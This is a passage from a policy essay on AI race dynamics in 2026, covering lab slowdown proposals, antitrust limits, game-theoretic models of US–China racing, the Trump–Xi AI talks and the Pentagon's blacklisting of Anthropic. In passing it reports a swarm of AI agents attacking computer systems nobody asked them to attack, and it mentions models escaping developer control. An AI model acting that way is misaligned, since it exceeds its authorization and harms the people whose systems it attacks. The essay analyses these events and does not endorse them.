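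This middle range gives the strongest reason to doubt that company rivalry makes a race unavoidable. Labs in this range might slow down if each had good reason to believe that the others would too. Fudenberg and Koh add that secrecy makes this harder. The longer a lab can hide its best model, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, and the more it can gain by breaking an understanding to slow down. Outside evaluators who see a lab's unreleased models could therefore help to slow a race, even though they don't limit the pace of development.

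An agreement among AI companies to slow down may also be illegal. Agreements among competitors to restrict output are suspect under US antitrust law, and a pact to develop AI more slowly can look like one. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* considers several forms of cooperation, including joint tests, shared incident reports and an agreed pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. The pause would affect speed most directly, and it is also the closest to an output restriction. The paper argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter companies from cooperating, even when the case would fail. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what safety cooperation the law allows.

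AI companies may have some legal room to agree on a slowdown. Gan notes that US guidance applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying research ventures and standards work, weighing their benefits against harm to competition. He would treat limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. Critics of a slowdown also have a point, since an agreement to hold back may protect incumbents' profits from newcomers.

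### The slowdown debate of autumn 2026

From September to December 2026, the labs had an unusual chance to show whether they would slow down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

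Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and left limits on speed for the second. This is what one would expect if the fear of rivals were real, because evaluators reduce a company's lead only a little, while a speed limit could reduce it a lot. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon voiced support for the idea, according to Fudenberg and Koh, but this did not commit any of them to slowing down first.

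On September 18, days after AI company leaders publicly supported slowing AI development, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. The subscribers alleged that this support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. The lawsuit doesn't establish that such support is illegal, but it gave executives a reason to be careful about discussing the pace of development with each other.

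On September 29, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for four layers of control at developers of frontier models: the company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees the results (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start".

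The accord sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. It could still reduce the danger if it led companies to do more safety research. In the model, raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power cuts the risk from 75 to 54 percent, a slightly larger reduction than one lab achieves by almost stopping. But the labs use part of the extra safety to go faster, raising their capability research from 50 to 75 percent. Under a common rule, the risk with the same safety share would be 4 percent. The accord doesn't tell companies how much safety research to do, so even the reduction to 54 percent is uncertain.

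### Anthropic's six-week delay

The nearest thing to restraint by a single lab came from Anthropic on November 30. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits and described what the company was already doing. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain the trained model. It was also moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). After training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model to improve future ones.

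Amodei considered six weeks "very substantial" for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind or ahead. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the passage. The AI Futures Project looked at the effect on the technology instead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the group's estimates:

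| Measure | Estimated effect (median) |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait after every new model | AI research becomes fully automated about 2 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | AI research becomes fully automated about 2 months later |

The group thinks that its model slightly underestimates the first effect. The delay does so little because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The waiting period applies to each new model, so its effects add up. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Even then, as Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They ran the group's takeoff model themselves and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence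 by 37 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the offer to a driver near a cliff in fog slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

If the estimate of two or three days is right, the delay is weaker evidence about competitive pressure than it first seems. A company that postpones dangerous capabilities by days may lose only days of its lead, which it could accept even in a fierce race. Moving more than 100 specialists away from the frontier was possibly the larger sacrifice.

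Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters figure cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's price is weak evidence, because the essay contained much else and investors may have judged the delay too short to matter. Still, the rise goes against the idea that any slowdown frightens shareholders.

An American lab that slows down alone mainly risks losing its place to another American company. Amodei says the leading American companies are a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but about a sixth of a nine-month lead over a Chinese lab. The American lead would also survive one lab's pause, since the other American labs would carry on.

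When all American labs consider slowing down together, the reason for limiting the slowdown changes, because the country's lead is then at stake. Amodei rejects a complete stop partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Company rivalry can explain why Anthropic won't slow down much alone, but not why he would limit a joint slowdown by all the American companies.

### The race to the top

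Amodei accepts that commercial pressure can produce a race to the bottom, in which companies become careless, but argues that a company can use the same pressure to improve its rivals' behavior. He calls this the "race to the top". Other companies can adopt safety methods once somebody publishes them. Responsible practices attract good researchers, so competitors copy those practices to hire them. Published analyses of risk also help outsiders hold the industry to account.

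When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Anthropic has more of this influence when it leads, though Amodei concedes that leading also speeds up the whole field.

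The argument is plausible for practices that are easy to copy. The best recent example is outside evaluation. Anthropic promised in September to admit evaluators, and later that month all six signatories of the White House accord accepted some form of outside audit. It's hard to say how much of this was due to Anthropic, because the accord followed a series of safety failures at several companies, including Anthropic, and the White House organised it.

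Restraint on speed has spread less well among AI companies. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before Claude was on the market, and other companies hurried to release their own chatbots. Anthropic gave up an early start, but its delay did not slow the industry.

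Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that leads in order to set an example draws its rivals into two races at once, a "race to the top" on safety practices and a race to build more powerful AI. He thinks this is worthwhile only if the practices at the top are good enough for the AI that the second race produces, and that they are far from good enough. He also notes that Anthropic could exert much of its influence from second place, since its CEO, Dario Amodei, says the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading.

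Gan's figures for the accord suggest how both men could be partly right. If competition pushed every lab to spend five times as much on safety, the risk would fall from 75 percent to about 54 percent, which is a large benefit. Most of the risk would remain because each lab would still gain from arriving first. Customers and recruits can reward a company for testing its models well, but they have less reason to reward it for offering a weaker model than its competitor's.

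In his November essay, Amodei goes beyond voluntary example and calls for laws that would block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved accordingly. He also wants to require every frontier company to observe a waiting period several times longer than the one Anthropic has adopted for itself.

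## Rivalry between governments over AI

Amodei wants to limit a joint slowdown by American companies because he fears what an authoritarian government would do if it developed advanced AI first. Officials in Washington share this fear, and officials in Beijing have a similar fear about the United States. These fears can keep a race going even if neither government wants to dominate the other.

### How fear turns into speed

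In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. With AI, the dilemma would begin with uncertainty. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way analysts count missile silos in satellite photographs, and that tests of what a model can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments may therefore disagree about which of them is ahead. A lab can also keep its strongest model secret, so each government has to guess at models it has not seen.

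Uncertainty is more frightening when a small lead might become decisive. If AI speeds up AI research, the leading country could quickly pull further ahead. It might then build new weapons, cripple its rival's computer networks or find the submarines that carry its rival's nuclear missiles. Experts disagree about whether this could happen. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, and others who expect spies to erase any lead. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, also doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, because the leader would still have to survive retaliation. But a government may act on even a small probability that a rival could gain such an advantage if it believes its survival is at stake.

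The frightened government may then speed up its own AI development and test less, or try to steal its rival's models. Patell and Guest worry most about a preventive attack, though the researchers they cite differ widely on how likely one is. A private lab can even provoke a response without any help from its own government. Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose program AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

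Finally, the first government sees its rival hurrying, takes this as proof that the rival wanted to win all along, and speeds up in turn.

An exchange in September 2026 followed part of this pattern. In his essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". The two requests fit together for an American who fears losing the lead, because a longer lead leaves more time to slow down safely. China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence of an American drive for "technological hegemony", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Stan remarks that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, summarized the essay fairly when he told the state-run Global Times that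 Amodei wanted China's cooperation eventually but would restrict its access to chips now.

A government could try to break the cycle by promising never to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. Patell and Guest see two obstacles to such a promise. A penalty for breaking it that looks large today might look trivial to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. The leaders who make the promise may also change their minds or lose office. But Patell and Guest think reassurance is easier if the rival already doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the United States would use one against it. Such a rival may need only a little more confidence to decide against an attack.

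### Temptation or mistrust

Even when two governments would both be safer if they slowed down, they might keep racing for either of two reasons. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but they both end up worse off than if they had held back. In a trust dilemma, each would prefer to hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it fears being left behind. Reassurance can solve a trust dilemma but doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a government that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by racing.

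Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the policy institute RAND, modelled this choice in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) write in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that the RAND model combines the two dilemmas in one framework. It accounts for what states earn from AI before AGI arrives, what they believe about the costs, and when they expect AGI, each of which could change a government's choice. For example, a government that earns from AI along the way has a reason to move fast even if AGI never comes, while one that expects AGI to be far off has less reason to gamble now.

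Roussel and colleagues built a model to answer critics who say that a moratorium on superintelligence can never be in a state's interest. Two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and pausing carries none. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. W corresponds to enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The main difference is C, the loss each state suffers in a catastrophe. C can be greater than 1, so a state may fear losing control of AI much more than a rival's victory.

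A simplified example shows why C matters so much. Take two equally capable states and set W to 1, so that the loser gets nothing. Suppose each has an even chance of winning if both make the same choice, but a state that races while the other pauses wins 80 percent of the time. These odds are invented. If a state that raced wins, its AI causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time. A state that races alone can then expect

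0.8 × 0.85 − 0.8 × 0.15 × C = 0.68 − 0.12C.

The other payoffs follow in the same way:

| What the two states do | Payoff if C = 1 | If C = 4 | If C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 0.56 | 0.20 | −0.52 |
| It pauses, its rival races | 0.08 | −0.28 | −1.00 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

If C is 1, a state gets a higher payoff by racing, whether its rival pauses (0.56 against 0.50) or races (0.28 against 0.08). This is a prisoner's dilemma, since both states would be better off if both paused. If C is 4, the game is a trust dilemma, in which each state's best choice is to copy the other. If C is 10, a state does better by pausing even if its rival races, because a second racer raises the risk of catastrophe from 12 to 15 percent, which outweighs the better chance of winning. The states' best choices change when C passes 1.5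 and again when it passes 7.5.

The example has so far treated the two states as equal, but the United States has a lead. Suppose the leader wins 90 percent of the time if both states make the same choice, and 70 percent if it pauses while the laggard races. If C is 2, the leader does better to pause, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard does better to race, because that triples its chance of winning from 10 to 30 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". The laggard pauses only if C is above about 3.4. If losing were less bad and W fell to 0.5, a C of about 1.2 would be enough. A leader that wants the laggard to pause too therefore has good reason to make losing less bad for it.

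Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are moving towards a moratorium because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. They cite a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures, a later warning about extinction signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and several opinion polls. This is good evidence of what researchers and the public think, but C in the model is the cost as a national leader sees it, and leaders may see it very differently. Roussel and colleagues also concede that room for a moratorium currently appears limited. States in their model can stop AI development simply by choosing to, so the model leaves out the private companies that a real government would have to restrain.

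A government's choice also depends on what it knows about its rival. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager studied this in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). In their model, as in Armstrong and colleagues', rivals trade safety for performance, but the better performer is only more likely to win, not certain to. They compared cases where capabilities are unknown, known only to their owner, and known to all. Rivals have little to gain by cutting corners if they learn that one is far ahead, but both may start cutting corners if they learn that they are close. Because these effects offset each other, the researchers found no general danger in making capabilities public. They did find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

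The importance of an American lead of six to nine months therefore depends on how AI develops. If AI improves gradually and rivals can catch up, the lead matters little, and neither government gains much by taking big risks over it. If AI starts to speed up AI research, the same lead might decide the race. The lead would cause the most trouble if both governments thought that the last few months would be decisive and that the gap might close before then.

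### What the United States government wants

The American government says openly that it is racing. Its main plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), begins by describing "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. President Trump has since declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and promised that the country will stay ahead of China, in remarks that Rendall and colleagues quote.

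The plan is less clear about what winning would mean. It says the country with the "largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits, which is more like a perpetual race for market share and influence than a sprint for AGI. Under the plan, the government mostly helps companies by removing regulations, speeding up permits for data centres and promoting exports of American AI. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is more like a state project. It directs the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for scientific research, and the order compares its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. But its purpose is to use AI in science, and it doesn't replace the frontier labs.

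Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. These export controls are better evidence of rivalry between governments than slogans are, because they cost American companies money. They are hard to explain without such rivalry, since a government that cared only about company profits would let Nvidia sell to everyone.

Washington has not applied the controls consistently, however. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. In November 2026 the government tightened the limits again, just before Trump met Xi, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump would be unlikely to sell computing power to his main rival for a share of the revenue if he believed it would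 soon decide who dominates the world. Supporters of such sales reply that selling the chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. On that view the sales are also part of the rivalry between the two countries, though the rivalry is over markets and influence.

Trump's wish to stay ahead also makes him reluctant to regulate AI. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recounts that at the September summit he agreed with Xi on an alert system for AI incidents, but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This is one of the clearest cases of state rivalry affecting safety, since he gave the rivalry as his reason. He might have opposed regulation even without China, however. His administration wanted less regulation in many other industries, and Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit*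 (2026) notes that he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

### What the Chinese government wants

There are reasons to doubt Rendall and colleagues' view that China is not yet racing for superintelligence. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of making the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The government has invested heavily in computing centres and chip factories. Leading Chinese companies also share the ambitions of American ones. In 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, used this plan to argue that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage.

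The plan shows that a large Chinese developer would probably keep developing AI if American labs stopped. But Alibaba is a company with shareholders and competitors, and its chief executive doesn't speak for the government. Treating his ambitions as the government's repeats the mistake of the Chinese military researchers who saw AlphaGo as a tool of the American government.

Since 2025, official Chinese policy has put more weight on using AI than on building the most advanced model. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The plan targets more than 70 percent uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. A country can reach such targets with good, cheap models, even if they come out months after the best American ones. A government that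 expected the first superintelligence to decide the rivalry would be unlikely to measure success this way.

Beijing's treatment of its AI companies also suggests that it has aims besides reaching the frontier first. Since 2023, developers have had to file public chatbots with the internet regulator and go through a security assessment before launch, partly so that the state can control what the chatbots say. The Financial Times reported that in September 2025 the same regulator told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. Chinese labs already had too little computing power, so in the short term the order could only slow them down. Its likely purpose was to create demand for Chinese chips. That makes much more sense if the government is preparing for decades of competition than if it expects AGI to decide the contest in two or three years.

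Beijing may also be making the best of a weak position. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest data centres in China, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX centre in Tennessee that is the largest in the world. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use electricity less efficiently. This comparison of two sites overstates the gap between the countries if China spreads its chips over more places. Dan Wang's estimate that American labs have about seven times China's capacity is a better guide.

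China might talk about wide use of AI because it has too little computing power to win at the frontier. If its factories learned to make enough good chips, its government might become more interested in reaching the frontier first. American export controls may have prevented that, as their supporters argue, but they also gave China a strong reason to build a chip industry that the United States can't cut off.

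Current evidence suggests that the American and Chinese governments both want to be the stronger AI power, but it is not clear that they are running the same race. The American government's explicit goal is to keep its companies ahead at the frontier. The Chinese government wants to stop relying on American technology and to have AI used in every part of the economy, while Chinese companies try to catch up at the frontier. If the United States started a single national AI project, Chinese officials might see it as a bid for a decisive advantage and begin the race that many Americans believe is already under way.

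### Public and private money

Spending is a rough measure of who drives AI development, and in the United States nearly all the money is private. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. In the same year, the Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Even if the government spent the full $800 million, that would be about 0.2 percent of what the four companies invested.

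The comparison is inexact because not all of the $410 billion went on AI, and the contracts, which mostly pay for using models in defence, leave out other public support. The CHIPS Act of 2022 alone set aside $39 billion to subsidise chip factories in the United States, though that money is spread over several years and covers many kinds of chips. Even so, private investors pay for most frontier AI development in the United States, which is consistent with Patell and Guest's view that US companies currently have the strongest motivation and ability to build powerful AI.

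The balance is different in China, where the state may have supplied more than half of capital spending on AI in 2025. Bank of America forecast that June that the total would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan ($84 to $98 billion) for the year, with up to 400 billion yuan coming from government. Government money doesn't necessarily pay for frontier models, because a local government may build a data centre to attract businesses or serve hospitals. In January 2025, Beijing set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), less than a sixth of what Alibaba alone plans to invest.

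By this test, companies drive the American side of the race, while the state plays a much larger role on the Chinese side. The US spends several times more than China, so most of the money behind frontier AI worldwide comes from companies. But companies might spend less without rivalry between governments, because investors may expect a government that fears China to give their companies lighter rules, public contracts and help in a crisis.

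### The Trump–Xi talks on AI

Officials from the two countries discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports. At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Each government then published its own account. The American one appeared in a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), whose terms The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets them beside the Chinese State Council's version:

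| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The texts agree on almost everything except what to call the technology. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The State Council still used "AI", as did Xinhua, the state news agency, in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The difference looks harmless as long as "super intelligence" is only Trump's word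 for all AI, but it could cause trouble in an emergency if American officials thought the channel covered only the most advanced models while Chinese officials expected it to cover every serious accident.

Neither text limits what either country may build or defines an incident. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). The two sides also promised to speed up work on communication in military crises (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). That work may prove just as useful if an AI accident looks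 like an attack.

Xi said AI must remain under human control, while Trump said he intended to "leave it exactly where it is" on regulating advanced AI and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail. China's government called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). About a week after the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported. The incident channel survived, so he seems to have been rejecting broader cooperation.

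Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more welcoming in a speech on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to keep competing while working together to reduce risks. He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. Sharing test methods would be a modest step, but it would address the uncertainty that starts the security dilemma, because a government that trusts its rival's tests has less reason to assume the worst.

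Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance, a news aggregator and therefore a weak source, reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. On the same day, Trump told other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Xi's call is only weak evidence that China would accept limits on itself, because China is behind and would benefit from almost any common rule that slowed the United States.

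The most specific result from Shenzhen concerns the military use of AI. Bessent said afterwards that both presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both armed forces follow it, the agreement could make an accidental war less likely, but it leaves each country free to build more capable AI as fast as it can. Similarly, a quick message through the incident channel about a model that has escaped its developer's control could stop the other government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not reassure a government that fears what a rival's AI can do when it works as intended.

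## How companies and governments push each other

Private companies build nearly all of the AI that the American and Chinese governments fear each other having. Developers can cite that fear to argue for lighter rules, and governments can use contracts and threats to change developers' terms of sale. A model launched to win customers can also alarm a foreign government or help a foreign competitor catch up.

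### Citing China against regulation

In early 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI strategy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the replies of several large American developers. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that state AI laws could damage national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google described a "global AI competition" and asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic wanted the government to remove regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid deployment, and warned that an energy shortage might force developers to move abroad.

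Abiri calls the reasoning behind such requests the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. It assumes that a lead will last, that regulation slows developers down, and that extra speed makes a country safer than oversight would. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. The most concrete evidence is against the first. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If a lead disappears that quickly, a country gains little by dropping a safety rule to get it. People who expect AI to speed up AI research would reply that even a short lead could be decisive.

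Companies have a commercial interest in this argument because one federal rulebook is cheaper to follow than fifty state ones, whatever China does. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, years before ChatGPT, included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. British arms makers also faced suspicion of exploiting a foreign threat after the naval scare of 1909.

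President Trump had already made American "dominance" in AI official policy in January 2025, about two months before the companies replied, so they did not have to persuade Washington that it was in a race. Google and Anthropic both repeated the word approvingly. Anthropic also asked for federal agencies that could quickly assess any powerful AI system, which suggests that it wanted more from the government than to be left alone.

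Fear of China can also lead to demands for more rules. In 2023 Amodei told Congress that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. In 2026 he cited the same fear to argue for restricting chip sales so that American companies would have room to slow down.

National security arguments against AI regulation do not always succeed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said was needed to keep the United States from losing to China, but Congress did not enact it. Abiri therefore goes too far in thinking that linking AI leadership to national security makes the case against regulation nearly irresistible.

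A similar argument may have influenced Chinese rules. Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to take the "high ground" in core AI technologies. In July 2023 the government dropped a plan to license every generative AI service in advance, though it kept security assessments and strict rules on content. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argues that this leniency could give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Abiri admits that the evidence about motives is circumstantial, because the government deliberates in private. Still, companies in each country can point to the other's leniency when they argue for looser rules at home.

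### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments also influence companies. On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued a strategy for "Military AI Dominance". The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would treat obstacles in testing and contracting as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He set up a team that could waive any requirement not written into law. Under Secretary Emil Michael promises in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* that the department will "match the velocity of America's AI industry". By his account, the military was trying to keep up with the companies.

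Hegseth also ordered that every contract for AI services allow the department "any lawful use" of the AI, which brought him into conflict with Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but refused to drop the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not anticipated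 what AI could do in surveillance when they wrote the existing laws.

On February 24, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were understandable. But he said the department had "many other vendors" that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions or declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems.

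Blacklisting Anthropic makes sense if the Pentagon can manage without Claude, but then the Pentagon would have little reason to force Anthropic to supply it. The threat to blacklist Anthropic depended on rivalry among companies, because Hegseth could drop one supplier only if others would take its place. The Pentagon had other suppliers because its 2025 contracts had also gone to Google, OpenAI and xAI, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*.

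Anthropic refused, and on February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Both allowed the Pentagon up to six months to replace Claude. Anthropic replied that no punishment would change its position and that it would go to court.

### What the other companies did

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) justifies the deal partly on the grounds that adversaries are adding AI to their military systems. The contract permits use for "all lawful purposes", the principle Anthropic had rejected. It bars the military from using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently, but only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

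OpenAI argued that its safeguards were stronger than those in Anthropic's earlier contract. It said it would run the models in the cloud, keep control of its own safety systems, and involve staff with security clearances. On March 2, OpenAI and the Department of War added an explicit ban on deliberate domestic surveillance, including surveillance using personal data bought from companies. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, then apologised for the memo's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

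OpenAI's deal made it easier for the Pentagon to do without Anthropic, but OpenAI did not simply undercut a more careful rival. It asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and told the government that it should not label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* includes briefs supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees, who wrote in a personal capacity, and from several technology trade groups.

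*Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano) describes plans to put another replacement, xAI's model Grok, on both classified and unclassified military networks. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, as of September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October and was starting to use frontier models tuned for the military.

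Hegseth had blacklisted Anthropic under two laws, and two courts reached opposite conclusions. In August, Lin ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She pointed out that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had it. She noted that Michael had told Amodei on March 4 that they were "very close" to a contract, two days after describing the company as an unacceptable security threat.

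In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

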